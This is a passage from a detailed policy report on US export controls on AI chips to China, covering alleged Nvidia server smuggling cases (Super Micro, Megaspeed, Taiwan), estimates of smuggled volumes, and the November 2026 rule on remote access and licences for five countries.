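3. The EAR forbid anyone to buy, use, finance or service an item if they know that someone broke the rules in making or supplying it.

BIS named Huawei's 910B, 910C and 910D and, in effect, told companies to assume that these chips violate US export controls unless they could show otherwise. It made an exception for people who obtain a chip only to analyse it. The case that a chip violates the controls is strong if its dies came from TSMC, but if they came from SMIC it depends on American jurisdiction over a Chinese factory, which Beijing rejects. China's Commerce Ministry warned that anyone who helped to enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

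The warning had little effect inside China, where companies bought all the Ascends they could get. It mattered more abroad, where a data centre that used them risked losing access to Nvidia chips. Within days of the guidance, a Malaysian official announced a plan to deploy 3,000 Ascends and then withdrew the statement. Huawei was again looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But Xu said the company did not plan to expand fully overseas while it could not supply its customers at home. For now, the memory shortage probably limits Ascend exports more than the American warning does.

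## How are restricted Nvidia chips smuggled into China, and how many get through?

Chinese companies that cannot get enough Ascends or licensed H200s can also buy restricted Nvidia chips from smugglers. In most of the known cases, a company outside China orders complete servers as if for its own use, then sends them to China. American prosecutors say one network bought about $2.5 billion of servers this way. Estimates of the whole trade range from tens of thousands of chips in a year to about a million in all. None is precise, but the trade is probably much larger than China's licensed purchases of the H200.

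### Who does what in a smuggling network

Export officials call the practice diversion, meaning a controlled item goes to a destination or user other than the one the seller declared. Smugglers deal mostly in servers because Nvidia's partners sell the chips that way, usually eight to a machine. The profits can be very large. In May 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors valued smuggled servers at about $312,500 each. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost about $840,000 on China's unofficial market. The difference of about half a million dollars per server would easily pay for forged paperwork, though the two prices are not strictly comparable because the Taiwanese servers had newer chips.

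The same five parts recur in court records:

- **The buyer in China** pays for the servers, often through a broker. Buyers are seldom among the defendants, and American courts could not easily reach them anyway.
- **The front company** is somewhere else in Asia. It places the order and tells the seller that it will use the servers itself.
- **The server maker** installs Nvidia's chips in its machines and is supposed to check the customer. In the largest cases, prosecutors accuse some of its own staff of helping the smugglers.
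- **The freight agent** repackages the servers or moves them to the next country, and may not know what is in the boxes.
- **The transit country** makes the first sale look ordinary. Selling an AI server to a genuine Malaysian or Japanese company usually needed no licence, but sending the same server on to China does.

### The Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a server maker in San Jose, California, is one of Nvidia's main partners. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who was also a director and senior vice president. They also charged Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom they call a "fixer". The fullest public account of the original charges is the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully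 Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Prosecutors allege that the scheme worked like this:

1. Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in South-East Asia, which prosecutors have not named, to order servers from Super Micro.
2. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan, and delivered them to the company.
3. The company had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China.
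4. The defendants and the company's executives prepared false records showing the company as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.

Both Super Micro and the US government inspected the company's purchases. Prosecutors say the defendants prepared for these visits by filling warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were nonworking replicas. They allegedly used some of the same dummies for Super Micro's audit in August 2025 and for a later Commerce Department inspection. If that is true, a supplier cannot learn much from counting servers in a warehouse.

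The $2.5 billion is the value of what the company bought in 2024 and 2025, and prosecutors have not said publicly that all of it reached China. They give a minimum only for the weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went there. At the Taiwanese price of $312,500 per server, that would be about 1,600 servers (13,000 chips), and the full $2.5 billion would be about 8,000 servers (64,000 chips).

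Newspaper reporting suggests a similar scale. In July 2025 the Financial Times wrote that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia processors had entered China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. The weeks prosecutors describe fall within that period, so this one network could have supplied about half of the total.

*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the indictment lists the H100, H200 and B200 as restricted chips. In 2025, BIS would probably have refused a licence for any of them.

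Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, under a deal with prosecutors. A judge is due to sentence him in September 2027, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has left Super Micro's board, pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang is a fugitive. The most serious charge carries up to 20 years in prison. Super Micro is not a defendant and says that it is cooperating with investigators, that the alleged conduct broke its policies, and that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

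Sun's plea is the best evidence so far that servers went to China illegally. It does not establish what Liaw knew or did, and the full $2.5 billion remains an allegation.

### Megaspeed of Singapore

Megaspeed runs data centres in South-East Asia and grew out of a Chinese video game company in 2023. In October 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products, and that the US Commerce Department and Singapore's police were looking into the company. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no reason to believe Megaspeed had diverted its products.

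*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the suspicion that Megaspeed rented computing power in its own data centres to Chinese companies, a practice that was mostly legal until November 2026. A separate suspicion is that servers bought for Megaspeed physically went to China, which would have been illegal all along.

Prosecutors made the second accusation on 8 December 2026, when they unsealed an indictment that replaces an earlier one in the Super Micro case. It adds a third current defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei "Sam" Shao. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) says that Shao used his companies to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia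 chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, notes that this appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling.

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the indictment and of other outlets' reports, gives the alleged sequence of events in 2025:

| Date | What prosecutors allege or the companies did |
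|---|---|
| Late February | Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on sales to Megaspeed |
| After the hold | Liaw asks Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers for Shao, and writes that the real buyer is Megaspeed |
| 1 April | Liaw thanks Shao for "bringing big business" |
| June | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its own no-sell list |
| July | Liaw urges Shao to order 256 more servers |

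A thousand servers would hold about 8,000 chips. If the allegations are true, the hold stopped Megaspeed from ordering servers in its own name, but it could still get them through another company. The Entity List has the same weakness. Nvidia also stopped dealing with Megaspeed about four months later than Super Micro did, although Nvidia and Super Micro work closely together.

Prosecutors say that Shao's customers included a Chinese conglomerate with ties to the military, and that one of his own companies develops parts for missile and radar systems. Such a link would support Washington's case for the controls, which is mainly military, although most of the known demand for Nvidia chips in China comes from internet companies. Prosecutors have yet to prove the link in court or show what the conglomerate used the servers for.

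Megaspeed is not a defendant. The company maintains that it operates legally and says it is looking into the matter itself. Shao is a fugitive, believed to be in China. Because Chang is also out of reach, Liaw may be the only one of the three to stand trial.

### Servers shipped from Taiwan

A much smaller case in Taiwan gives the most detailed public record of where smuggled servers went. In May 2026, prosecutors in Keelung detained three men and seized 50 Super Micro servers. They accused the men of misstating the goods and their destination on export forms, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. The forms listed a country in north-east Asia as the destination, but the buyers allegedly came from China, Hong Kong and Macau.

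The case attracted attention at first because one shipment had gone through Japan. By the time prosecutors brought charges on 24 August, they had found that most of the servers took other routes. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) gives their count:

| Route | Servers |
|---|---|
| Through Indonesia | 50 |
| Directly to China | 16 |
| Through Japan and then Hong Kong | 8 |
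| Stopped in Taiwan | 56 |

The 74 servers that got through contained Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. At eight chips per server, they held about 590, and at the prosecutors' price they were worth about $23 million. The authorities stopped 43% of the servers they know about, but that figure is a poor guide to how often smugglers succeed in general because it excludes undetected shipments.

AP reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. They include an Nvidia manager and two former Super Micro employees. Prosecutors call the manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips, and want the maximum sentence of five years for the manager and three other defendants. Nvidia said it would work with the Taiwanese authorities to resolve the allegations. Super Micro said its own cooperation with investigators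 led to the arrests of the two former employees.

Taiwan's prosecutors also said that company staff were supposed to make an on-site visit to anyone buying more than eight high-end AI servers, which should have prevented the sales. Such a check depends on honest employees, and both this case and the New York one largely involve employees accused of dishonesty.

American prosecutors have brought similar cases in 2026. In March, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against three men accused of trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California hardware company and ship them to China through Thailand (*Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*). Constantin reports that in early October prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

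### Nvidia's answer, and why Jensen Huang's troubles matter

Nvidia has long played down smuggling. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The company also argued that year that building a data centre from smuggled parts was a bad bargain, because Nvidia services and supports only authorised products. This is probably true, since a large training system is hard to keep running without the manufacturer's help. But server prices in China suggest that many buyers are willing to do without that help.

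Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026, after revelations about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, after President Trump intervened. The indictment does not name the executive or allege wrongdoing by her. Prosecutors have not accused Huang or Nvidia of taking part in the scheme, and Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 6 December that the Justice Department had no evidence that Huang had broken the law.

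The affair affected export policy mainly by making smuggling a subject for politicians as well as customs officers. The Commerce Department announced its rule on remote access while Huang was out of office, although officials had probably begun work on it earlier. In early December, Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee. Its chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to the package of chip bills the same week.

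Huang told the senators that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, but promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. He said Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because the company would not open some boxes. He argued that leaks were hard for Nvidia to control because they probably came from its "customer's customer's customer".

That explanation fits some of the trade, since Nvidia sells most of its chips to server makers and may never deal with the final buyer. It fits the two best-documented cases less well, because Liaw co-founded one of Nvidia's direct customers and the manager charged in Taiwan worked for Nvidia itself. If prosecutors are right about them, better checks on Nvidia's own staff and direct customers would have helped.

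Nvidia now seems more cautious. *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), cites a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia had told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro have reportedly told customers there that they cannot deliver servers already on order. This will make smuggling through the region harder, but it will also do considerable harm to honest data centre companies there.

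### Estimates from cases and interviews

The best-known early estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote in June 2025 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They had no direct count, so they based the range on press reports of particular deals and other partial evidence.

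This method depends on guessing how much of the trade reporters have missed. The true total is twice what they reported if they found half the deals, but twenty times as much if they found one in twenty. That is why the top of the range is more than ten times the bottom. The study's most useful finding is that even a cautious reading of the evidence gives at least 10,000 chips in a year.

Later court cases suggest that the low end of the range is too low. Prosecutors value the New York, Taiwan and California cases at about $2.8 billion in total. At $312,500 per eight-chip server, that is about 72,000 chips over roughly two and a half years. Some of those chips may not have reached China, and most of the charges are untested, but the total includes only networks that investigators have discovered.

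### What trade statistics suggest

SemiAnalysis uses a different method and arrives at a much higher number. Nanos and colleagues write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. They say their researchers have consistently seen more Nvidia chips leave factories than they can find in data centres outside China. Much of their evidence is private or available only to paying subscribers, but they also make an argument from public customs data, which anyone can check. It goes like this:

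1. Suppose a Taiwanese factory sells a server to a company in Malaysia, which sends it on to China. Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, because it counts goods by where it ships them. China records an import from Taiwan, because it counts goods by where they were made.
2. China's figure for servers from Taiwan should therefore exceed Taiwan's figure for servers sent to China by roughly the value of the goods that went through other countries. In the latest data, China's figure is 75 times as high.
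3. The gap does not prove smuggling, because the customs code also covers ordinary servers, which companies may lawfully send through Malaysia.
4. The price is more revealing. In 2026 the average value of the servers traded through Malaysia and Indonesia rose to between $350,000 and $450,000, far above the price of an ordinary server.
5. SemiAnalysis concludes that most of this trade is in AI servers and puts its value at no less than about $11 billion in 2026.

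The price argument is stronger than it may seem. If an AI server costs $450,000 and an ordinary one $15,000, an average price of $400,000 would mean that about 89% of the machines were AI servers. Those would make up more than 99% of the total value, so including a few ordinary servers would hardly change it.

At $400,000 each, $11 billion would buy 27,500 eight-chip servers, or 220,000 chips. A Blackwell server of that size draws up to about 14 kilowatts, and cooling and other equipment might add a quarter, so these servers would need nearly 500 megawatts. The public trade data for 2026 could therefore account for about a third of SemiAnalysis's 1.5 gigawatts. The rest would have to come from earlier years or from routes missing from the public data. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source is chips re-exported from the United States.

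### How many chips is 1.5 gigawatts?

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts can power depends on the type of chip and on whether the figure includes cooling and other equipment. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system draws about 145 kilowatts, or 2.0 kilowatts per chip. The next table divides 1.5 gigawatts by these per-chip amounts, first for the servers alone and then with 25% added for everything else.

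| Chips | Servers alone | With 25% for the rest of the site |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s | 1,180,000 | 940,000 |
| All Blackwells | 740,000 | 600,000 |

A mixture would fall in between, so 1.5 gigawatts is roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million chips. If SemiAnalysis counted only the rated power of the chips, without the rest of the server, the number would be higher. By TPP, a B200 is worth about 2.3 H100s, so all of these cases come to between 0.9 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents. On Epoch AI's figures, Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100 equivalents of their own in 2026.

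### What the customs data cannot show

Customs officers record a shipment's value and number of units but not the chip model, so SemiAnalysis overstates the reliability of the public statistics when it calls them "infallible". A unit is usually one server but could be a whole cabinet, and a cabinet of ordinary servers could also cost $400,000. High memory prices in 2026 made ordinary servers more expensive too, though they still cost far less than AI servers.

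Some Taiwanese-made AI hardware also enters China legally, including the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold under licence. Those chips had to pass through the United States, so they should not affect the averages for Malaysia and Indonesia, but they widen the overall gap between the Chinese and Taiwanese figures. Servers with chips below the export limits can take any route.

Other errors make the estimate too low. The suspects in Taiwan allegedly declared their servers as other goods, which would keep them out of the figures for servers. Chinese importers may have less reason to lie to their own customs officers, because US export law does not bind those officers. This could explain why so much of the trade is visible.

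The customs figures also leave out chips that stay abroad. Until BIS issued its guidance on 31 May 2026, suppliers may have sold hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia, according to TrendForce's *U.S. Moves to Block AI Chip Exports to Overseas Chinese Units* (2026). Those sales exploited a gap in the rules, and adding them to the smuggling figures would overstate how many chips are in China.

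The estimates cover different periods, so they are closer than they appear. CNAS's median for 2024 is 140,000 chips, and the trade data suggest 220,000 for 2026. If the 2025 figure fell between those, the three-year total would be a little over half a million, just below the bottom of the range for 1.5 gigawatts. Half a million is a reasonable guess, and a million is possible if SemiAnalysis is right about re-exports from the United States.

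The figure for 2026 alone matters more for judging the controls. If the 220,000 chips are all Blackwells, they have about as much computing power as 500,000 H100s. That is nearly half the computing power of the chips Chinese companies will make this year, and more than five times what Nvidia's licensed H200 sales seem to have provided.

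## Can Chinese companies still use restricted chips in other countries?

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's best chips in data centres abroad, without smuggling them into China. Since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply chips that a Chinese company will own abroad, although for about a year it was unclear whether BIS was enforcing the requirement. Renting the chips from another company was generally legal until 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence for chips that they know will go to a data centre that rents Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. Smaller rentals are still legal, and so are Chinese-run data centres in the United States.

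### Why renting was legal

A customer who rents a chip over a network, which export lawyers call remote access, never receives the chip. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS confirmed this in 2014, eight years before it restricted any AI chips. A Malaysian company could therefore buy H100s without a licence and rent them to a customer in Beijing who could not lawfully have bought them. BIS warned in May 2025 that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence, but this did not affect ordinary commercial rentals.

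These rentals could be large. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asian data centres.

The owner of rented chips can cut off a customer's access, and a Chinese military laboratory would hardly want to run secret work on a foreign company's computers. The US government's military argument for the controls is therefore weaker for rented chips than for chips in China. Its argument about competition is just as strong, because a company that trains a model abroad can copy it back to China. DeepSeek's V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters, which fill about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each and would take about nine minutes to download over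 a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

### How the headquarters rule fell into doubt

The restriction on buying comes from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which also introduced the performance density limit. From 17 November 2023, a supplier needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in Macau or a D:5 country, wherever the company itself was. This requirement covered ByteDance's subsidiary in Malaysia, but not Malaysian companies there.

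In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration replaced this with a much more ambitious system. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for the fastest AI chips everywhere in the world. It also controlled the parameters of certain advanced models that their developers had not published. How easily a buyer could get chips depended on its country:

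- Companies from the United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips for use in those countries with few restrictions.
- Most other countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, each had an allocation of 790 million TPP to last through 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s.
- Macau and the D:5 countries, including China, still faced a presumption of denial.

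Companies could obtain some chips outside the national allocations. Small buyers could use a licence exception, although suppliers had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to JD Supra. An operator could also ask BIS to vet its data centres. BIS explained in its published answers about the rule that a company approved for a country would get its own allocation there, and its chips would no longer count against the country's.

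Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May, after protests from chip companies and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement.

This left it unclear whether exporters still needed a licence to sell the fastest chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement based on a company's headquarters out of its own paragraph and into the new worldwide licence requirement for those chips. If BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could argue that the headquarters requirement no longer applied either. The headquarters requirement for the weaker chips in 3A090.b had not moved, so the doubt concerned only the fastest chips,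 which Washington most wanted to keep from Chinese companies.

The situation became more confusing in May 2026, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that BIS's announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS sent it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, thought the finding probably had little practical effect, since the auditors cannot make BIS enforce anything.

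BIS answered the question on 31 May, more than a year after creating the problem. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the headquarters requirement still applied because it predated the AI Diffusion Rule. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but it came too late to stop the sale of perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

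The guidance did little about those chips. It let "bona fide operators" of data centres keep using and servicing the chips they had "until further notice", though Rosenbaum and Levitt note that it did not define the term. It also referred exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations, so BIS evidently thought some of the sales might have been illegal. Whether or not the sale was legal, a Chinese company that took delivery before June 2026 could probably keep its data centre running.

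### How much computing power can a Chinese company rent?

The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts the chips that a data centre uses rather than renting itself, which let BIS leave most of its 2009 position in place. The licence requirement begins when a data centre provides "significant" computing power to companies from Macau or a D:5 country. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. The threshold appears to apply to all of a data centre's Chinese customers together.

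| Chip | TPP | Number of chips within the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| B300 | 13,500 × 4 = 54,000 | 222 |
| Rubin | about 35,000 × 4 = 140,000 | 85 |

The number of chips an operator can rent out without a licence falls quickly with each generation, partly because newer chips are especially fast at 4-bit arithmetic and TPP is based on the precision that gives a chip its highest score. A B300 is no faster than a B200 at the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, but its TPP is one and a half times as high. An operator could rent Chinese customers only one of Nvidia's 72-chip Rubin cabinets without a licence.

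The threshold is low for a company that wants to train a leading model but fairly high for anyone else. DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, or about two months on roughly 2,000 H800s. The same run would take about five months on 758 H100s, which do arithmetic at the same speed. But V3 is two years old, and the companies with the best models now train on tens of thousands of chips or more. The Indonesian deal for INF Tech would have been nearly seven times the threshold.

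The rule counts "linked data centres" together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by spreading its Chinese customers over several of them. Linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data. Suppose a company has three sites, each renting 300 H100s to Chinese customers. Each site provides 4.7 million TPP, well below the threshold, but if the sites are linked, their combined 14.2 million TPP exceeds it. Morrison Foerster suggests that such companies consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

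The rule does less to stop a Chinese company from renting smaller numbers of chips from several unrelated operators. Ten operators could together provide thousands of H100s without any of them exceeding the limit. Splitting a training run across ten distant sites would be slow and difficult, but a company that only wanted to answer users' questions could send different users to different sites.

### What a supplier has to know

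A supplier must apply for a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which the EAR defines broadly, at the time of the transaction. The likely use may be easy to judge if a data centre has already signed a lease with ByteDance, but much harder if it has no customers yet. The supplier must also consider a tenant's ultimate parent company, so a tenant registered in Singapore may count as Chinese.

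The operator also takes on some of the risk, because it needs a licence if it buys chips for Malaysian customers and later rents them to Chinese customers above the threshold. It cannot rely on the de minimis rule, even if the American chips are only a small part of a foreign-made server.

Export law is harder to apply to chips that are already serving Chinese customers, because nobody is shipping them. The rule gives their operators 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a cloud company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for an operator that never intends to buy another American chip. BIS could still put such an operator on the Entity List, where it put Megaspeed, the Singapore company at the centre of the smuggling investigation, on 25 November.

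*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports an exemption for the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use to select which products or videos a user sees. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on such a system, and to Chinese retailers that sell abroad. It probably also lets the US government avoid a dispute over services that millions of Americans use. But the same chips can also train language models, and an outsider cannot easily tell which task they are being used for, so much will depend on what evidence BIS asks operators to keep.

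### Licences for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whoever the data centre's customers are. The official reason, which Stan quotes, is that these countries have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The rule formally restores the older licence requirement for countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include several Gulf states.

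Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from the new licence requirement for the five countries if their suppliers send BIS regular reports, which Stan says are due monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian, Japanese or British company would need one to do the same. The exemption does not seem to cover remote access, so Microsoft would still need a licence to give Chinese customers remote access to more than 12 million TPP.

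The next table shows how the two parts of the rule work together. It assumes that the chips are H100s and that customers do not use them for recommendation systems.

| Arrangement | Before the November rule | Now |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's subsidiary buys chips in Malaysia | Licence needed, though in doubt from May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence needed |
| A Malaysian company rents 2,000 chips to Chinese customers | No licence | Licence needed for both the country and the use |
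| A Malaysian company serves only Malaysian customers | No licence | Licence needed for the country |
| An American company in Malaysia serves only American customers | No licence | No licence, but regular reports |
| A Japanese company in Japan rents 500 chips to Chinese customers | No licence | No licence |
| A Chinese company runs a data centre in the United States | No licence | No licence |

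The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited Malaysia to a fixed allocation of chips, and has now imposed a licence requirement on Malaysia with no published allocation. The new requirement covers far fewer countries, but under the old rule a Malaysian company planning a data centre could have looked up the country's limit.

Washington may also penalize countries that tolerate evasion. Stan reports that Commerce will watch for such countries, and that the possible penalties include restrictions on their exports to the United States.

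### Who wrote the rule, and what do lawyers dispute?

BIS published the rule, but said in its announcement that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS has not explained the wording, which could be a way of avoiding blame or simply a description of what happened. Either way, the officials who must now interpret the rule apparently did not draft it.

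BIS presented the rule as a way to align controls on remote access with those on shipments. Morrison Foerster objects to statements in the text about whether earlier data centres that served Chinese companies were legal, calling them "significant but contestable". According to Wiley, US export controls did not previously stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in restricted countries.

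Wiley seems to have the better argument about ordinary rentals. An operator who relied on BIS's published position for 17 years had good reason to think it was acting legally. The position would not protect a supplier that disguised a sale of chips to a Chinese subsidiary as a rental, or one that knew of a military use, and officials may suspect that some past deals were like this. The dispute matters because a company that now applies for a licence to continue a service must describe that service to the government, which could lead to an investigation if officials think the original deal was illegal.

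### Cancelled shipments and frozen loans

The effects in South-East Asia began before the rule was published and soon went further than its text requires. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) cites bankers who said that banks had stopped about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres by 13 November, three days before the government released the rule. The banks were presumably reacting to the Megaspeed scandal and expectations of new controls.

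Nvidia has halted AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, but apparently not to Brazil. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026) says it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. If the halt also applies to American customers, Nvidia is being stricter than the government, since those customers do not ordinarily need a licence.

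Operators complain mostly about uncertainty. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) relays an unnamed cloud executive's complaint that nobody knew how to apply for a licence while the 90 days were running out, and that the result was "sheer chaos". Cloud executives have an obvious interest in a longer deadline, but the complaint is believable, given who drafted the rule and how few staff BIS has to handle the applications.

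Data centres with Chinese tenants are in the worst position. Nanos and colleagues write that some are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. In one case, banks suspended $500 million of credit for a project linked to ByteDance, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026). In the five countries, selling the chips would require a licence unless the buyer was American, so American cloud companies may be able to buy them cheaply.

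These reports show that the rule has frightened suppliers and lenders. It is not yet clear how much computing power Chinese companies have lost, because existing services can continue until February and nobody has published a total for the chips they rent. The loss could be large if BIS refuses most applications, but it would be much smaller if BIS approves them or if operators reduce their Chinese business to just below the threshold.

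### How the five countries have responded

Malaysia has the most to lose, and its government has both cooperated and complained. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021 (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The government had already begun requiring permits to re-export American AI chips in July 2025. A few days before the rule came out, the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to let it monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026).

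After the announcement, Johari told operators to comply. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, and that it was investigating claims that companies had re-exported chips. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari wanted Washington to clarify how licensing would work and what the rule meant for data centres that serve third parties. A landlord or cloud company could hardly sign a new customer without knowing how the rule applied to those data centres.

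By 1 December the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was taking a firmer line. He accepted the rule for American firms but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The rule does nearly the opposite, since it is easiest on American firms and hardest on everyone else. Malaysia can welcome any investors it likes but cannot make Nvidia supply them, so Anwar's objection will matter only if he can bargain for licences.

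CNA's *US AI chip export curbs* (2026) reports that Indonesia's government said it was reviewing the possible effects, while analysts warned of harm to investment and to data centres already running. Much of the business at risk in Singapore is only invoiced there. Inquisitr cites $104 billion for Nvidia's 2025 revenue through its Singapore subsidiary, but many customers have the goods delivered elsewhere. Malaysia says it is working with Singapore and the United States to stop smuggling.

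Brazil is a surprising inclusion on the list, and The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't explain it. The article suggests that the most likely reason is a large data centre that TikTok plans to use at the port of Pecém, in the north-east. If that is right, Washington is concerned about a Chinese company using chips in Brazil, which "diversion" describes poorly. TikTok's recommendation system might be exempt from the remote-access control, but the chips would still seem to need a licence because they are going to Brazil.

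### Data centres in the United States and the Remote Access Security Act

The most striking gap is in the United States itself, where Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre and use it from abroad. BIS applies the headquarters requirement to "all destinations outside the United States", and the new control applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Moving a chip from an American warehouse to an American data centre involves none of these.

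Letting Chinese companies use restricted chips in data centres they own in the United States has some logic. American officials can inspect a building in Texas far more easily than one in Malaysia, and secretly shipping the Texas servers to China would break export law. The government could also cut the data centre off at short notice, and it has other powers to block foreign investments that threaten security. But none of this stops the owner from training a model there and sending it to China. Chinese companies would also have to compete for scarce electricity and accept the risk that the US government will change its policy, which may be why this option has attracted less attention than data centres in South-East Asia.

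The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate the remote use of a controlled item as well as its export. BIS could then require a licence when a Chinese company used a restricted chip over a network, wherever the chip was and whenever it was installed. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives, which passed it by a large majority in January 2026.

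The act would also give the November rule a firmer legal basis. BIS now has to control a service indirectly, through the chips that provide it, and can do no more than threaten an operator that already has all the chips it needs. Under the act, it could regulate the service directly. However, the act would not by itself prohibit any rental, and BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much computing power to cover.

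On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues listed the act as pending legislation. The act was not among the three chip measures reported to be in the House's defence bill four days later, so Congress may have to consider it separately in 2027.

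## How can governments find out where the chips are?

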